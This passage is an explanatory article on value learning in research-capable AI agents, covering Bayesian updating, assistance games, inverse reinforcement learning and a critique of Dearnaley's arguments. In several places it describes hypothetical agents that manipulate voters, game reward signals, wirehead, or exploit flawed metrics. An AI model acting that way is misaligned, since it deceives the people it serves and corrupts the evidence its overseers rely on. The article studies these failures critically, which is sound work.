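# Value learning in AI agents that do science and engineering

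## What a value learner is

A value learner is an artificial agent that starts out uncertain about what people value, learns it from evidence, and acts on its current estimate of those values. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, even a thermostat. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. The agent learns people's values, rather than being given them, because nobody knows how to write them down completely enough for a very capable machine to pursue the written version safely.

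The difficulty gets worse when the agent can do research. A household robot mostly deals with situations that people formed opinions about long ago. A science-capable agent, meaning an AI that can carry out original scientific and engineering research at least as well as a skilled human, will keep producing materials, organisms and machines that nobody has judged before. Its estimate of human values has to cover those too.

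### Three ways to give a machine a goal

Suppose a town asks an AI agent to plan what to build on its river. The engineers could write the goal by hand as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that people prefer. They might score every plan by the electricity it yields minus what it costs. Anything the formula omits counts for nothing, including the fish and the houses downstream. Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* that a strong optimizer often pushes the omitted variables to extreme values, because nothing in the formula constrains them and moving them may raise the score slightly.

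One of Soares's examples is a 2001 proposal by Hibbard to train a system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build a machine that produces as much recognized happiness as possible. Soares points out that the best-scoring plan is to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recognizer. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Forbidding particular plans doesn't help much, because the machine is still maximizing recognized happiness. If the dolls are forbidden, the next-best plan may be to drug people, and if drugs are forbidden too, it may be to stimulate people's brains directly.

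The town could skip the formula and use a reward signal. Council members press a button when they like what they see, and the agent learns by trial and error whatever behavior brings the most presses. This is reinforcement learning, and its problem is that the presses become the goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, imagines a machine that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and so may learn to stare at photographs of one. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, catalogue such failures, including wireheading, where an agent short-circuits its own reward channel. They also describe ways to remove the source of each type of failure.

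A value learner would treat the same button presses as clues about the values it is trying to learn. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes from an online reading group, describes an owner who keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A reward maximizer ends up trying to get the owner to say the word, and tricking the owner works as well as earning it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about hidden values, so a trick would only spoil the evidence. It may even do things it expects its owner *not* to call friendly, if the values it has inferred support them.

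One reader of those notes objected that the distinction is empty, because an example counts as positive whenever the owner says "friendly", so torturing him until he says it also fits the training data. The reply was that this depends on the agent's model of cause and effect. If the agent models the word as a consequence of the action being good, then forcing the owner to say it does not make the action good. That reply holds up, but somebody has to build in the causal model. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, included the same condition in his definition of value learners, which can learn and maximize an initially unknown utility function so long as their designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it.

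Some designs fall in between. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then training a policy, the part of the system that picks actions, to maximize that reward. The goal comes from people, but a policy that receives a single learned score, with no indication of how uncertain it is, will maximize that score much as it would a handwritten one.

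Learning what people value is also no use unless the agent acts on it. Soares compares this to people understanding that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still using contraceptives. A machine could likewise model human wishes in great detail and be indifferent to them.

### One update, worked through

The agent usually learns by Bayesian updating. In the river example, it considers two hypotheses about what the town wants. One is that residents mostly want the river to stay as it is, and the other is that they mostly want cheap power. Having no reason to favor either, the agent gives each a probability of 0.5 before it sees any evidence. This starting probability is called the prior.

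Now the agent proposes a dam, and the town votes it down. The likelihood is how probable this rejection would be if a particular hypothesis were true. Say it is 0.8 if residents want the river to stay as it is, and 0.2 if they want power. (Even a town that wants power may vote down a dam now and then, because voters misread the plan.) Multiply each prior by its likelihood:

- River stays as it is: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
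- Cheap power: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The two products add to 0.5. Dividing each by that total gives 0.8 for the first hypothesis and 0.2 for the second. These are the posterior probabilities, meaning the probabilities after taking the evidence into account. They serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

The result depends heavily on the agent's starting probabilities. If the agent had given the first hypothesis a probability of only 0.1, the same vote would have raised it to about 0.31. The likelihoods matter just as much. The 0.2 is an assumption about how often people who want one thing mistakenly vote as though they wanted another.

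To choose a plan, the agent combines these probabilities with a score for each plan under each hypothesis. Suppose the alternative to the dam is a small weir with a turbine, which both kinds of town would tolerate. The scores below are invented, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Plan | Score if the town wants the river as it is | Score if it wants power | Average before the vote | Average after the vote |
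|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | −2 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Weir | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The dam looks better before the vote, and the weir looks better afterwards. Averaging is only the simplest rule for choosing, but it is enough to show that a value learner differs less from an ordinary optimizer than one might expect. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, grants that uncertainty about the objective makes no difference if no more evidence about it can ever arrive. The agent can average over its hypotheses once and treat the average as a fixed goal. A river agent with no prospect of a vote would behave exactly like one whose engineers had set the values at 4 for the dam and 3 for the weir.

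The difference appears when the agent can still get evidence before it acts. If it can hold the vote before it builds, it builds the weir after a rejection and the dam after an approval, which raises its expected score from 4 to 5.3. Russell therefore distinguishes this approach from older AI by the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it runs.

### Where the idea came from

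The theoretical predecessor of the value learner is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computation. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, updates those weights by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The reward signal is a fixed part of the setup, so AIXI can learn about its environment but not about what is worth doing in it.

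Dewey's value learner keeps AIXI's machinery but replaces the reward with a pool of possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability given what the agent has seen and done. Readers of the proposal have asked why anyone should expect the pool to contain an adequate utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also moves AIXI itself beyond simple rewards, by letting the agent assign a utility to each possible history of interaction. This allows a wider class of goals, which is different from learning which goal is right.

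Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took up Dewey's model and illustrated it with an AI told to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. The AI can't read them, but it can form hypotheses about them, assign those hypotheses probabilities, and act on its best estimate while it looks for more evidence. Bostrom had little hope for the alternative of specifying values by hand. As Petersen reports, he argued that a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness must define happiness down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. He didn't think value learning was ready to use either, and called the full calculation "wildly computationally intractable".

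Petersen adds a philosophical worry, which he calls Hume's dilemma. To learn a goal rather than just change it, an agent needs some standard by which the new goal is better, but then that standard was its real final goal all along. He answers that final goals start vague, and that an agent can fill them in by reasoning toward the most coherent overall set of beliefs and aims. The envelope suggests a more deflationary answer. The agent has one final goal that never changes, to realize whatever the envelope contains, and it learns about the contents rather than about the goal itself. This seems fine as engineering, but the designers still have to specify which envelope they mean, and Petersen is right that most of the original problem reappears there.

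By 2015 the proposal was familiar enough for Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, to compare it in passing to the way children pick up values. Soares compared it to image recognition. Writing a formula that finds cats in a video is close to impossible, yet people can train a system to find them, so perhaps they can also train one to recognize good outcomes. He also listed ways the analogy fails, including that an outcome is a much stranger object than an image and that it isn't clear what a set of labeled outcomes would look like.

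Russell introduced the idea to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he set out three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. He finds it odd that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that their systems could not be certain about the state of the world or the effects of actions, yet mostly went on assuming certainty about the objective. In his formal version, the assistance game, a person knows the payoff and a robot must maximize it without knowing it. Because the person knows the robot is watching, she may start to teach it what she prefers.

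### What "human values" might denote

Value learning assumes that there is something definite to learn. The most modest candidate is one person's preferences, but even those are hard to define. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that preferences inferred from choices make a poor definition of values. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one psychological test, children may point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they'll get the tray they *didn't* point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five anyway. A machine that only recorded their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala's preliminary alternative defines values as concepts that people have come to feel good or bad about because situations of that kind brought reward in the past.

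A second candidate is an aggregate of many people's preferences, as in the river vote. Somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's, and whether a sadist's preferences count. Russell lists both as open problems. Ethicists have proved that no such aggregate can meet certain reasonable-looking demands all at once, and Eckersley concludes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a general AI should not have a utility function at all. Including only the machine's operators would make the problem smaller, but Soares regards a superintelligence controlled by a small group as an extraordinary moral hazard.

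The third candidate is what people would want if they were better informed. In Paul Christiano's version, as summarized in *Superintelligence 21*, the target is whatever a simulated person would report as his values after using a great deal of computing power to think about them. This handles the misread ballot, but it may not yield a single answer. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post about inferring a complete utility function from behavior, several commenters accept that a person's considered goals might depend on which convincing moral arguments he happens to hear. One of them hopes that these goals would still cluster around what the person cares about now. The post's author maintains that a best utility function exists as long as one can rank all possible courses of action. A critic answers that the ranking would consist of hard judgment calls, made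 by a standard nobody can describe.

Nobody has settled which target a value learner should have, and the choice affects the arithmetic. The voters' rejection of the dam is good evidence of what they wanted that day, but weaker evidence of what they would want after a year of studying flood records. A designer who wants to learn their considered view should choose likelihoods closer together than 0.8 and 0.2.

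### Why research ability changes the problem

Soares opens his paper with the example of a machine told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects, or covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. People would want such a machine because it could find plans its programmers never imagined, but the programmers would not have thought to forbid the harmful ones.

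Much simpler optimizers already do this on a small scale. In a 2002 experiment that Soares describes, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm ran on real hardware, where it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation limited to the features people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary standalone oscillator.

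New technology can also lead people to revise the values themselves. Sotala gives the example of American land law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. After the airplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, because otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala guesses that the right was narrowed because this took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. An agent that had recorded only the old preference ("ownership extends upward without limit") could not have worked this out without also knowing why people held it. An agent capable of doing science could often face similar cases.

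Finding out why people hold a preference is empirical work. The agent has to form hypotheses about what people care about, test their predictions against evidence and drop those that fit badly, roughly as an anthropologist does with an unfamiliar society. Sotala needed reinforcement learning theory, emotion research and moral psychology even to propose a definition. A system can learn someone's taste in films without any of this. But when an agent creates a situation far from anything people have judged, it needs much the same skill to investigate how people would feel about the situation as it used to create it. Roger Dearnaley, in forum posts since 2023, argues further that scientific ability brings caution about values. Soares's contraception example gives a reason to hesitate, since the ability to study what people want does not by itself make a machine care about the answer.

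## The argument that scientific ability brings caution about values

People in AI alignment have long worried that a powerful agent would push a flawed measure of human values too far, or go on trusting its picture of those values in situations the picture doesn't cover. Dearnaley thinks an agent with these weaknesses would also be a bad scientist, and that a bad scientist isn't dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Dearnaley is an independent alignment researcher who used to work as an AI engineer and has postgraduate experience in theoretical physics. He published the argument in May 2023, on the forum LessWrong, as *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*. He doesn't number his premises, but there are four:

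1. An AI dangerous enough to matter must be able to do original science.
2. Doing science takes a particular set of abilities, such as weighing rival hypotheses and noticing where a model stops working.
3. Those abilities apply equally to models of what people value.
4. The AI is a value learner, so it wants to get those models right.

He concludes that such an agent would notice when it was over-optimizing a flawed measure and would fix the problem itself. It would also want to do alignment research, because whatever people turn out to value, knowing more about it helps the agent provide it.

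In a later comment, Dearnaley said his thinking had moved on a bit. He still held that some alignment failures would stop an agent from doing science reliably, and that an agent with those failures is therefore not a risk to human survival. His examples were over-optimizing a measure, using models outside the range where they hold, and failing to cope when a new theory replaces the concepts of an old one. By this argument, anyone who fears a failure that seems obvious has to explain why a very capable agent wouldn't also find it obvious and fix it in time.

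### What he says a scientist needs

Dearnaley's requirements follow, in roughly his order. Where he gives no example, the invented river town supplies one.

- The agent holds several conflicting hypotheses at once and revises their probabilities as evidence arrives. After the town rejects the dam, it doesn't discard the idea that residents mostly want cheap power.
- It starts from guessed priors and knows that they are guesses, since no real machine has AIXI's unlimited computation. Dearnaley expects evidence to wash out most of the error. One rejected dam left river agents with different priors far apart, but after four independent rejections, agents that began at 0.5 and 0.1 would stand at 0.996 and 0.966.
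- It invents new hypotheses. Perhaps residents care little about either the river or the power, and voted against the dam because it would flood a cemetery.
- It finds experiments that cost less than the knowledge is worth, and it counts the cost under every hypothesis that is still plausible. Asking residents about low water is cheap whatever they value. Draining the river for a week to see who complains is cheap only if they don't much mind.
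- It corrects for selection. An agent that compares thousands of plans and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably picked an overestimate, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Physicists face the same problem when they search so much data for a signal that chance alone is bound to produce one.
- It separates known odds from guessed ones. It can bet freely on a well-understood lottery. When the probabilities themselves rest on guesses, a condition called Knightian uncertainty, it should lean toward the worse possibilities, because acting on a wrong theory is a bit like acting at random. Dearnaley's example is an exam with five options per question, where random answers pull the score toward 20 percent. A good student loses by that.
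- It knows where each of its models stops working. In theory quantum electromagnetism predicts all of chemistry, but the calculations are too large for present computers, so chemists use coarser models that hold only over a limited range.

Most working scientists would recognize these habits, and Dearnaley doesn't claim to have discovered them. He argues that anyone who builds an AI scientist must build them in anyway. He complains that alignment researchers ask how to stop a neural network from scoring human values badly on unfamiliar inputs as though the problem were specific to values. Any AI scientist has to be able to tell when a model is being used outside the range where it is reliable, so he would leave that work to the much larger number of people who make AI more capable.

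### Does a dangerous AI have to be a scientist?

Dearnaley starts by setting aside AI that is superhuman only at manipulating people, because he thinks an AI could hardly improve itself explosively without being able to do research. That seems right, but an AI could do enormous harm without improving itself. For example, it could talk officials into giving it control of a power grid without discovering anything new. It would need an intuitive sense of how to persuade people, which it could get from practice, as confidence tricksters do, without ever testing a hypothesis about why its methods work.

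Dearnaley's later writing makes the exclusion look less safe. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, his long March 2026 review of the field, he says that lying, deceiving and blackmailing take less than human intelligence. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learned these behaviors from human text. He adds that succeeding at them against us would take more than human intelligence. That is doubtful, because people often fall for human swindlers.

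The claim that science takes these particular abilities is easier to defend, though some people would object to its Bayesian wording. *Against strong bayesianism*, another forum post, accepts Bayesian statistics as a tool but denies that Bayes' rule sets a useful ideal for thinking about AI or human reasoning. Dearnaley's argument requires only rough updating from guessed priors, which is less than that ideal, and he lists the invention of hypotheses separately because updating alone doesn't produce any. His argument still works if science is a loose collection of methods, provided they include caution in unfamiliar situations.

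Every individual scientist may not need that caution. Human science works despite many overconfident scientists because other people check their results. A large group of AI systems might likewise make real discoveries even if each system is careless, as long as the results are checked elsewhere. But their decisions about what people want could go unchecked unless somebody had set up a similar process for those decisions.

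Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to side with Dearnaley here. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. Reed argues that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only seem to approach superintelligence, because its gains in test scores wouldn't carry over outside the laboratory. If so, an AI that overestimates its own progress doesn't become very powerful. But Reed thinks the solution is to use the AI in the real world, where mistakes show up, and this works better for correcting mistakes about rivers than mistakes about what people value.

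### Facts push back harder than values

Dearnaley treats a model of human values as one more scientific model. To score a plan, the agent has to predict what will happen and whether people will be glad of it. The outcome must therefore lie inside the region of validity of both its physical models and its models of people, meaning the range of situations where their predictions are reliable. When the agent isn't sure of this and the outcome could be very bad, it should hold back. He allows exceptions for careful experiments and for desperate gambles.

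An agent like this would repeatedly reach the limits of what it knows about people's wishes and have to learn more before going further. Dearnaley suspects that this could slow progress after human-level AI arrives, and that the bottleneck might be customer surveys. He expects the slowdown to vary by technology. Finding out which side effects people would accept from a cancer cure may be much easier than finding out how an AI could take over functions of government in a way they would find acceptable.

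However, surveys are a poor substitute for laboratory instruments, because the agent can influence the answers. Suppose the river agent predicts that a weir will raise the water by half a meter. A gauge will show whether it was right, however the agent presented the plan. Suppose it also predicts that residents will like the weir. It shows them a flattering drawing, they vote yes, and the prediction counts as a success. If the drawing misled them, the agent's theory of their values passed the test despite being wrong, and the agent now has evidence that flattering drawings win approval.

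*Why Agent Foundations?* argues more generally that things that look good to people usually are good in everyday life, but that looks become a less reliable guide when something is heavily optimized for them. Its example is food made for Instagram, such as burgers and milkshakes arranged like bouquets, which is impractical to eat and tastes mediocre. Training will also select for bad things that people label "good".

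Dearnaley could answer that any competent social scientist knows about leading questions and would treat the vote as biased evidence. This is partly right, since the agent could return a year later to ask who regrets the weir, or compare voters who saw the drawing with voters who read the flood records. These checks would catch many mistakes, but they also depend on somebody's judgment. If the agent is wrong about when people judge well, it will trust the wrong answers, and no instrument can expose the error. So the statistical methods do carry over from physics to values, as Dearnaley claims, but an error about values can go undetected for much longer.

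He concedes that statistical problems are probably more common and more difficult in the soft sciences, and that what people want in the aggregate is a soft-science question. He can also imagine an early AI that is good at some of the hard sciences and poor at the social ones, yet already able to improve itself explosively. He replies that a value learner in this position would see its weakness as urgent and deal with it first. That work would consist of computer science and statistics, which are hard sciences and so within its abilities.

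One problem with that reply is that an agent that is poor at social science may also be poor at noticing this weakness, particularly if people keep approving its plans. Better statistical methods alone also won't enable it to tell when people mean what they say. The reply also depends on the agent wanting to understand people for their own sake.

### Where the motive comes from

Two agents with the same knowledge of the river town can act differently if their goals differ. One is a value learner. The other wants as much electricity as possible and studies the residents only because they can vote on the dam. When both discover that people love the river as it is, the value learner abandons the plan for the dam, while the electricity maximizer moves the vote to a holiday weekend so that fewer residents will take part.

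The electricity maximizer may have every ability on Dearnaley's list. It will even correct for over-optimization when it estimates the dam's output, because an accurate estimate helps it maximize electricity. But it has no reason to correct its designers' mistake of using electricity as a stand-in for what the town wanted. Scientific skill helps an agent judge how well its plans serve its goal, but it gives the agent a reason to correct errors about what people want only if its goal is already to do what people want.

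Dearnaley says at the outset that he will consider only value learners, and he predicts disaster if anyone builds a science-capable AI around a hand-written utility function. Much of his conclusion therefore depends on the premise that the AI is a value learner, and his argument includes no method for making that true. He does argue that a capable value learner, once built, would handle a number of technical problems by itself. He wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to build one that was well enough aligned to start with.

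He returned to the gap in 2024, in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*. He accepts the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have any goal, but calls it uninformative. Engineers build AIs on purpose, so the goals AIs actually have should cluster around the intended ones. He then lists what an AI would need in order to move from roughly right values to better ones. It must be willing to revise its own goals, the revisions must aim at what people want, and they must make progress overall, which would take a difficult research project. He thinks that an AI would easily understand that people want it aligned, but concedes that it would care about this only if it were already approximately aligned.

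The same post does try to give the AI a reason to care, with an argument addressed partly to future AI readers and based on the meaning of "purpose". The purpose of a spider's web is to catch prey, because that is what the spider needs it to do. In the same way, an AI's purpose is whatever its makers intended, or should have intended, and an AI that falls short of that purpose ought to be fixed. An electricity maximizer could agree with all of this as a point about how people use words and still want electricity.

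Dearnaley's own life offers a counterexample, though he uses it to make a different point. He writes in the 2026 post that he has understood since his teens what evolution shaped him to do. He considered becoming a sperm donor to spread his genes but never got around to it. He is happily married with a child, and follows the motives that evolution actually gave him. He concludes that simple motives can keep guiding a being that fully understands them and could probably throw them off. That may be true, and it is somewhat reassuring if engineers can install the right motives. But his story also repeats Soares's contraception example, because knowing what evolution shaped him to do didn't make him want to do it.

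Dearnaley's critics mostly attack this point. Under *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, an earlier post of his, one commenter observed that everyone agrees value learning would be a great thing for an AI to want, but that opinions on how hard this is to bring about range from really easy to almost impossible. Dearnaley replied that he had come to think it was a good deal easier than he used to assume. *Foom & Doom 2* takes the opposite view, predicting that without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly and won't care whether even its own programmers live or die. Such an AI could be an excellent scientist. The list of scientific abilities doesn't help decide which side is right, because the disagreement is about which goals engineers will manage to give their machines.

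### A critic built from many models

In 2023, Dearnaley knew of no way to give even a well-motivated agent the abilities on his list using only a deep neural network and the training techniques of the time. There was evidence that some language models update in a roughly Bayesian way on the text they are given, but he thought that wasn't enough, because the system would also have to tell known odds from guessed ones and check whether each of its models still applied. He suspected that this would require at least a much more complex network design, and might not be possible with neural networks alone.

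His alternative starts from how human scientists work, which is with equations, programs and written argument and rarely by gut feeling. He proposes splitting the agent's long-term planning between an actor, which suggests plans, and a critic, which scores them. This division is common in reinforcement learning, where the critic is usually a single neural network. Dearnaley's critic would be a collection of separate models, each with its own stated range. Some would be equations or software, some statistical models of people's preferences, and some would use a language model to handle symbols. He compares the result to the work of an advertising company's data-science team.

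For the river, one model might predict flooding, another the price of power, and a third how residents feel about changes to the view. The critic would combine these predictions into an estimate of how much people would value the dam, with an upper and a lower bound. If the dam was larger than any in the survey data, the model of residents' feelings would flag it as out of range, and the bounds would widen. Economists and regulators could inspect much of this directly, an advantage over one large network that outputs a score.

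The proposal has a circularity, however. Dearnaley expects science-capable AIs to write most of the critic themselves, building on earlier human research, so something else would have to keep them cautious until they had done so. He describes the task for human researchers as building a first value learner good enough to take over the alignment work, without running too much risk.

### The argument in March 2026

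Dearnaley regarded the worry about over-optimization as settled by the time of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*. One heading describes coping with Goodhart's law as inherent to the scientific method, and the discussion ends with "Problem solved."

He sketches a solution in which the agent penalizes plans whose value it is uncertain about. Following a rule of thumb from experimental physics, he subtracts five standard deviations from the agent's average estimate of a plan's value. If the agent values a dam at 10, with a standard deviation of 2, the dam counts as 0. A weir valued at 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, counts as 2, so the agent prefers the weir. He puts the chance that the true value is below the reduced figure at about 1 in 100,000. For a normal distribution it is nearer 1 in 3.5 million, but he also says that the right number of deviations depends on the problem. He repeats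 that an agent that couldn't do anything of this sort couldn't do science by itself, so it couldn't improve itself and people wouldn't let it run their society.

This argument applies to an agent choosing among plans, but not to the training that produced the agent. Dearnaley acknowledges in the same post that Goodhart effects and reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in whatever scores it, still affect language models when developers use reinforcement learning on them. A training procedure has no scientific judgment and strengthens whatever scores well. The finished agent will use whatever caution it has to pursue the goals that training left it with.

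He also now assumed that the first very capable AIs would be language models or would have one to consult. He saw no explicit planning loop in current systems except when they reason step by step in text, and he suggested simply prompting them to use proper statistics when they do. He expected them to be wary of the unknown by default, because the people they imitate are. He no longer saw ignorance of human values as much of a problem, because he thought language models had been superhuman at answering questions about those values since around GPT-4.

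The remaining problem is the AI's motive. Dearnaley writes that the risk of extinction comes from an AI not caring whether people live, and that alignment has to be a terminal goal, something the AI wants for its own sake. Language models add a new difficulty because he sees them as actors with no fixed goal, whose goals change with the character they are playing. He compares aligning them to nailing jello to a wall. His preferred remedy is to train them from early on with large amounts of text in which AIs act out of selfless goals.

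He guessed that the field was 10 percent of the way to solving alignment, or perhaps 20 percent excluding the more routine work. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe had fallen by at least half, mostly because of language models, but he still thought it far too high. In 2023 he had expected capable value learners to keep themselves on course better than people could. By 2026 he was unwilling to let near-human AI finish the alignment work unsupervised, and compared that to asking what may be a fox to design the hen-house. His earlier view was about agents that are already value learners, so it is compatible with his later distrust of systems whose goals nobody can yet vouch for. He wanted many more people working on the problem, and proposed that the field grow by 50 percent a year instead of its current 20.

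## Inferring values by Bayes' rule, and what the evidence cannot settle

Dearnaley's argument takes for granted that an agent can learn what people want from evidence, much as it learns anything else. Dewey's proposal from 2011 gives this process a precise form. In *Learning What to Value*, the agent gives each action it could take now a score, and picks the action with the highest one. In slightly simplified notation:

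score(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × ( Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) )

Here h is one possible complete record of what the agent will have done and observed by the end. P(h | past, a) is the probability of that record, given what has happened so far and that the agent takes action a now. U is one utility function from the pool, and U(h) is the record's score under U. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given the record. The inner sum averages a record's score over the pool of utility functions, and the outer sum averages the result over possible records.

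P(U | h) depends on the future record, including evidence the agent hasn't seen yet. This is why the river agent from the first section prefers building after a vote, with an expected score of 5.3, to building without one, with an expected score of 4. The 5.3 is the average of 3, for the weir after a rejection, and 7.6, for the dam after an approval.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* argues that an agent following Dewey's rule can't rewrite its utility function by tampering with itself, because the probabilities P(U | h) determine in advance which events count as evidence. This is a reply to the worry that an agent that judges actions by a future estimate of its goal might arrange to end up with a goal that is easy to satisfy. The argument is correct, but the protection depends heavily on how those probabilities are set. Suppose the river agent could run a misleading campaign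 that guarantees an approval. If P(U | h) is the same however the approval was obtained, the campaign scores 7.6 and beats the honest vote. If P(U | h) takes the campaign into account, a guaranteed approval carries no information, the dam still scores 4, and the honest vote wins.

Dewey left P(U | h) for the designers to supply, so they need a rule for how strongly each thing people do or say counts for or against each hypothesis about what those people value.

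### Reading rewards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the most developed attempt at such a rule. It infers the reward someone was pursuing from their behavior, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behavior that earns it. Early methods returned a single reward function, although the evidence usually fits several. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give a small example with four states, in which a person always heads back toward the same group of three. She might value any one of the three, so their method has the agent assign a probability to every possible reward function.

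To update those probabilities, the agent needs a likelihood for each action. Ramachandran and Amir assume that better actions are exponentially likelier:

P(action a in situation s | reward R) ∝ exp( α × Q(s, a, R) )

Q(s, a, R) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the person can expect if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number α measures how much the agent trusts her to choose well. The agent also assumes that she is trying to maximize her total reward, isn't experimenting, and doesn't change how she chooses over time. It can then multiply the likelihoods of all her observed actions and update as it did after the river vote.

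How much the agent learns from a choice depends on α. Suppose the river town's council must choose between the dam and the weir, with the scores in the earlier table standing in for Q. A council that wants the river left alone prefers the weir by 5 points, and one that wants power prefers the dam by 7. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the council wants the river left alone, then sees it choose the weir. With α at 1, the probability rises to 0.999. With α at 0.1, it rises only to 0.65, because a council that chooses so carelessly would often pick the weir even if it wanted power. With α at 0, it stays at 0.5. If α were −0.1, meaning that the council tends to choose what it likes less, the probability would fall to 0.36.

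The prior also matters, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest fitting it to the problem. If most situations are probably neutral, the prior should favor rewards near zero. If the person is probably heading for a few goals, it should favor rewards near the extremes. They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One of the simulated experts had stopped learning a little short of the best behavior, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, and its policies lost less reward. These experts were only mildly imperfect, however, and they were trying to maximize reward, as the method assumes.

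### When the person knows she has a student

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with having a robot watch people and infer their rewards. The first is that a robot that sees people drinking coffee every morning might start wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. She would teach the robot more by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare beans, though neither gets her coffee any sooner.

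The original version of Russell's assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. It starts with a random draw of a parameter θ, which determines how much everything is worth. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human sees the value drawn. At each step both observe the state of the world, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. No rule requires the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have reason to, because they share a payoff that only the human knows.

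In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes any two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. If the human considers only the value of her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The pair's total output is then worth 51 instead of 47.84.

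A method that assumes people act as they would if nobody were learning from them can misread people who are trying to help it learn. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot learned little from an expert's direct route except where the highest reward was. An instructive route that also visited other rewarding spots gave the robot a better overall estimate of the rewards.

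They also prove that the game is easier to solve than it looks. Games in which two players have different private information are extremely hard in general, but here θ is the only private information. The search for the best pair of strategies therefore reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything. Some best pair exists in which both players act only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ, apart from the human's own knowledge of θ. The reduced problem can still be very hard. And the best pair assumes that human and robot have coordinated perfectly in advance, which the paper acknowledges a real system could not count on. (A later variant, the off-switch game, asks when the robot would let the human turn it off.)

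The more doubtful assumption is that the human knows θ. The forum post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* collects familiar remarks that suggest otherwise, such as someone saying they thought they wanted a thing, tried it and found it "pretty meh". People have a best guess about their own values and revise it. For example, a resident may sincerely teach the river agent that he wants the dam, then find out after it opens that he doesn't.

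There may also be no single θ to know. Eckersley argues that the impossibility theorems of ethics also apply to value learning, because the conflicts behind them will appear in people's answers. Supervisors who compare outcomes two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits all three answers, so a learner that must produce one has to contradict at least one answer. Eckersley would let the learner leave some pairs unranked. He proves that in a cycle like this it must leave at least two pairs unranked, because if only one were, the other rankings would determine it. Most learning systems instead treat such answers as ignorance or indifference, although the person may be torn between the outcomes.

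### Hypotheses about error

A supervisor who contradicts herself may have conflicting values or may have made a mistake. To judge which, the agent needs a model of human error, meaning a hypothesis about how people's words and actions depart from their values. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, that model is a single parameter, α. Dearnaley proposes that the agent consider much richer hypotheses, each a complete worldview that covers how the world works, what people value, how they go wrong in expressing it, and what they were asking the agent to do.

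The last part is there because an instruction like "do what we want" is vague. If the agent asks for clarification, people may well answer that they don't know how to pose the question properly and want the agent to work that out too. One worldview might hold that they meant their present wishes, another that they meant what they would want after a year of studying the flood records. Dearnaley bundles the parts together because each one changes what the evidence implies about the others. If a worldview includes the belief that people are often confused, somebody saying "that's nonsense" should hardly affect its account of their values.

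Suppose a person either wants a plan or doesn't. She is also either reliable, answering correctly 95 percent of the time, or confused, saying "no" half the time regardless of what she wants. The agent gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. It asks whether she wants the plan, and she says "no".

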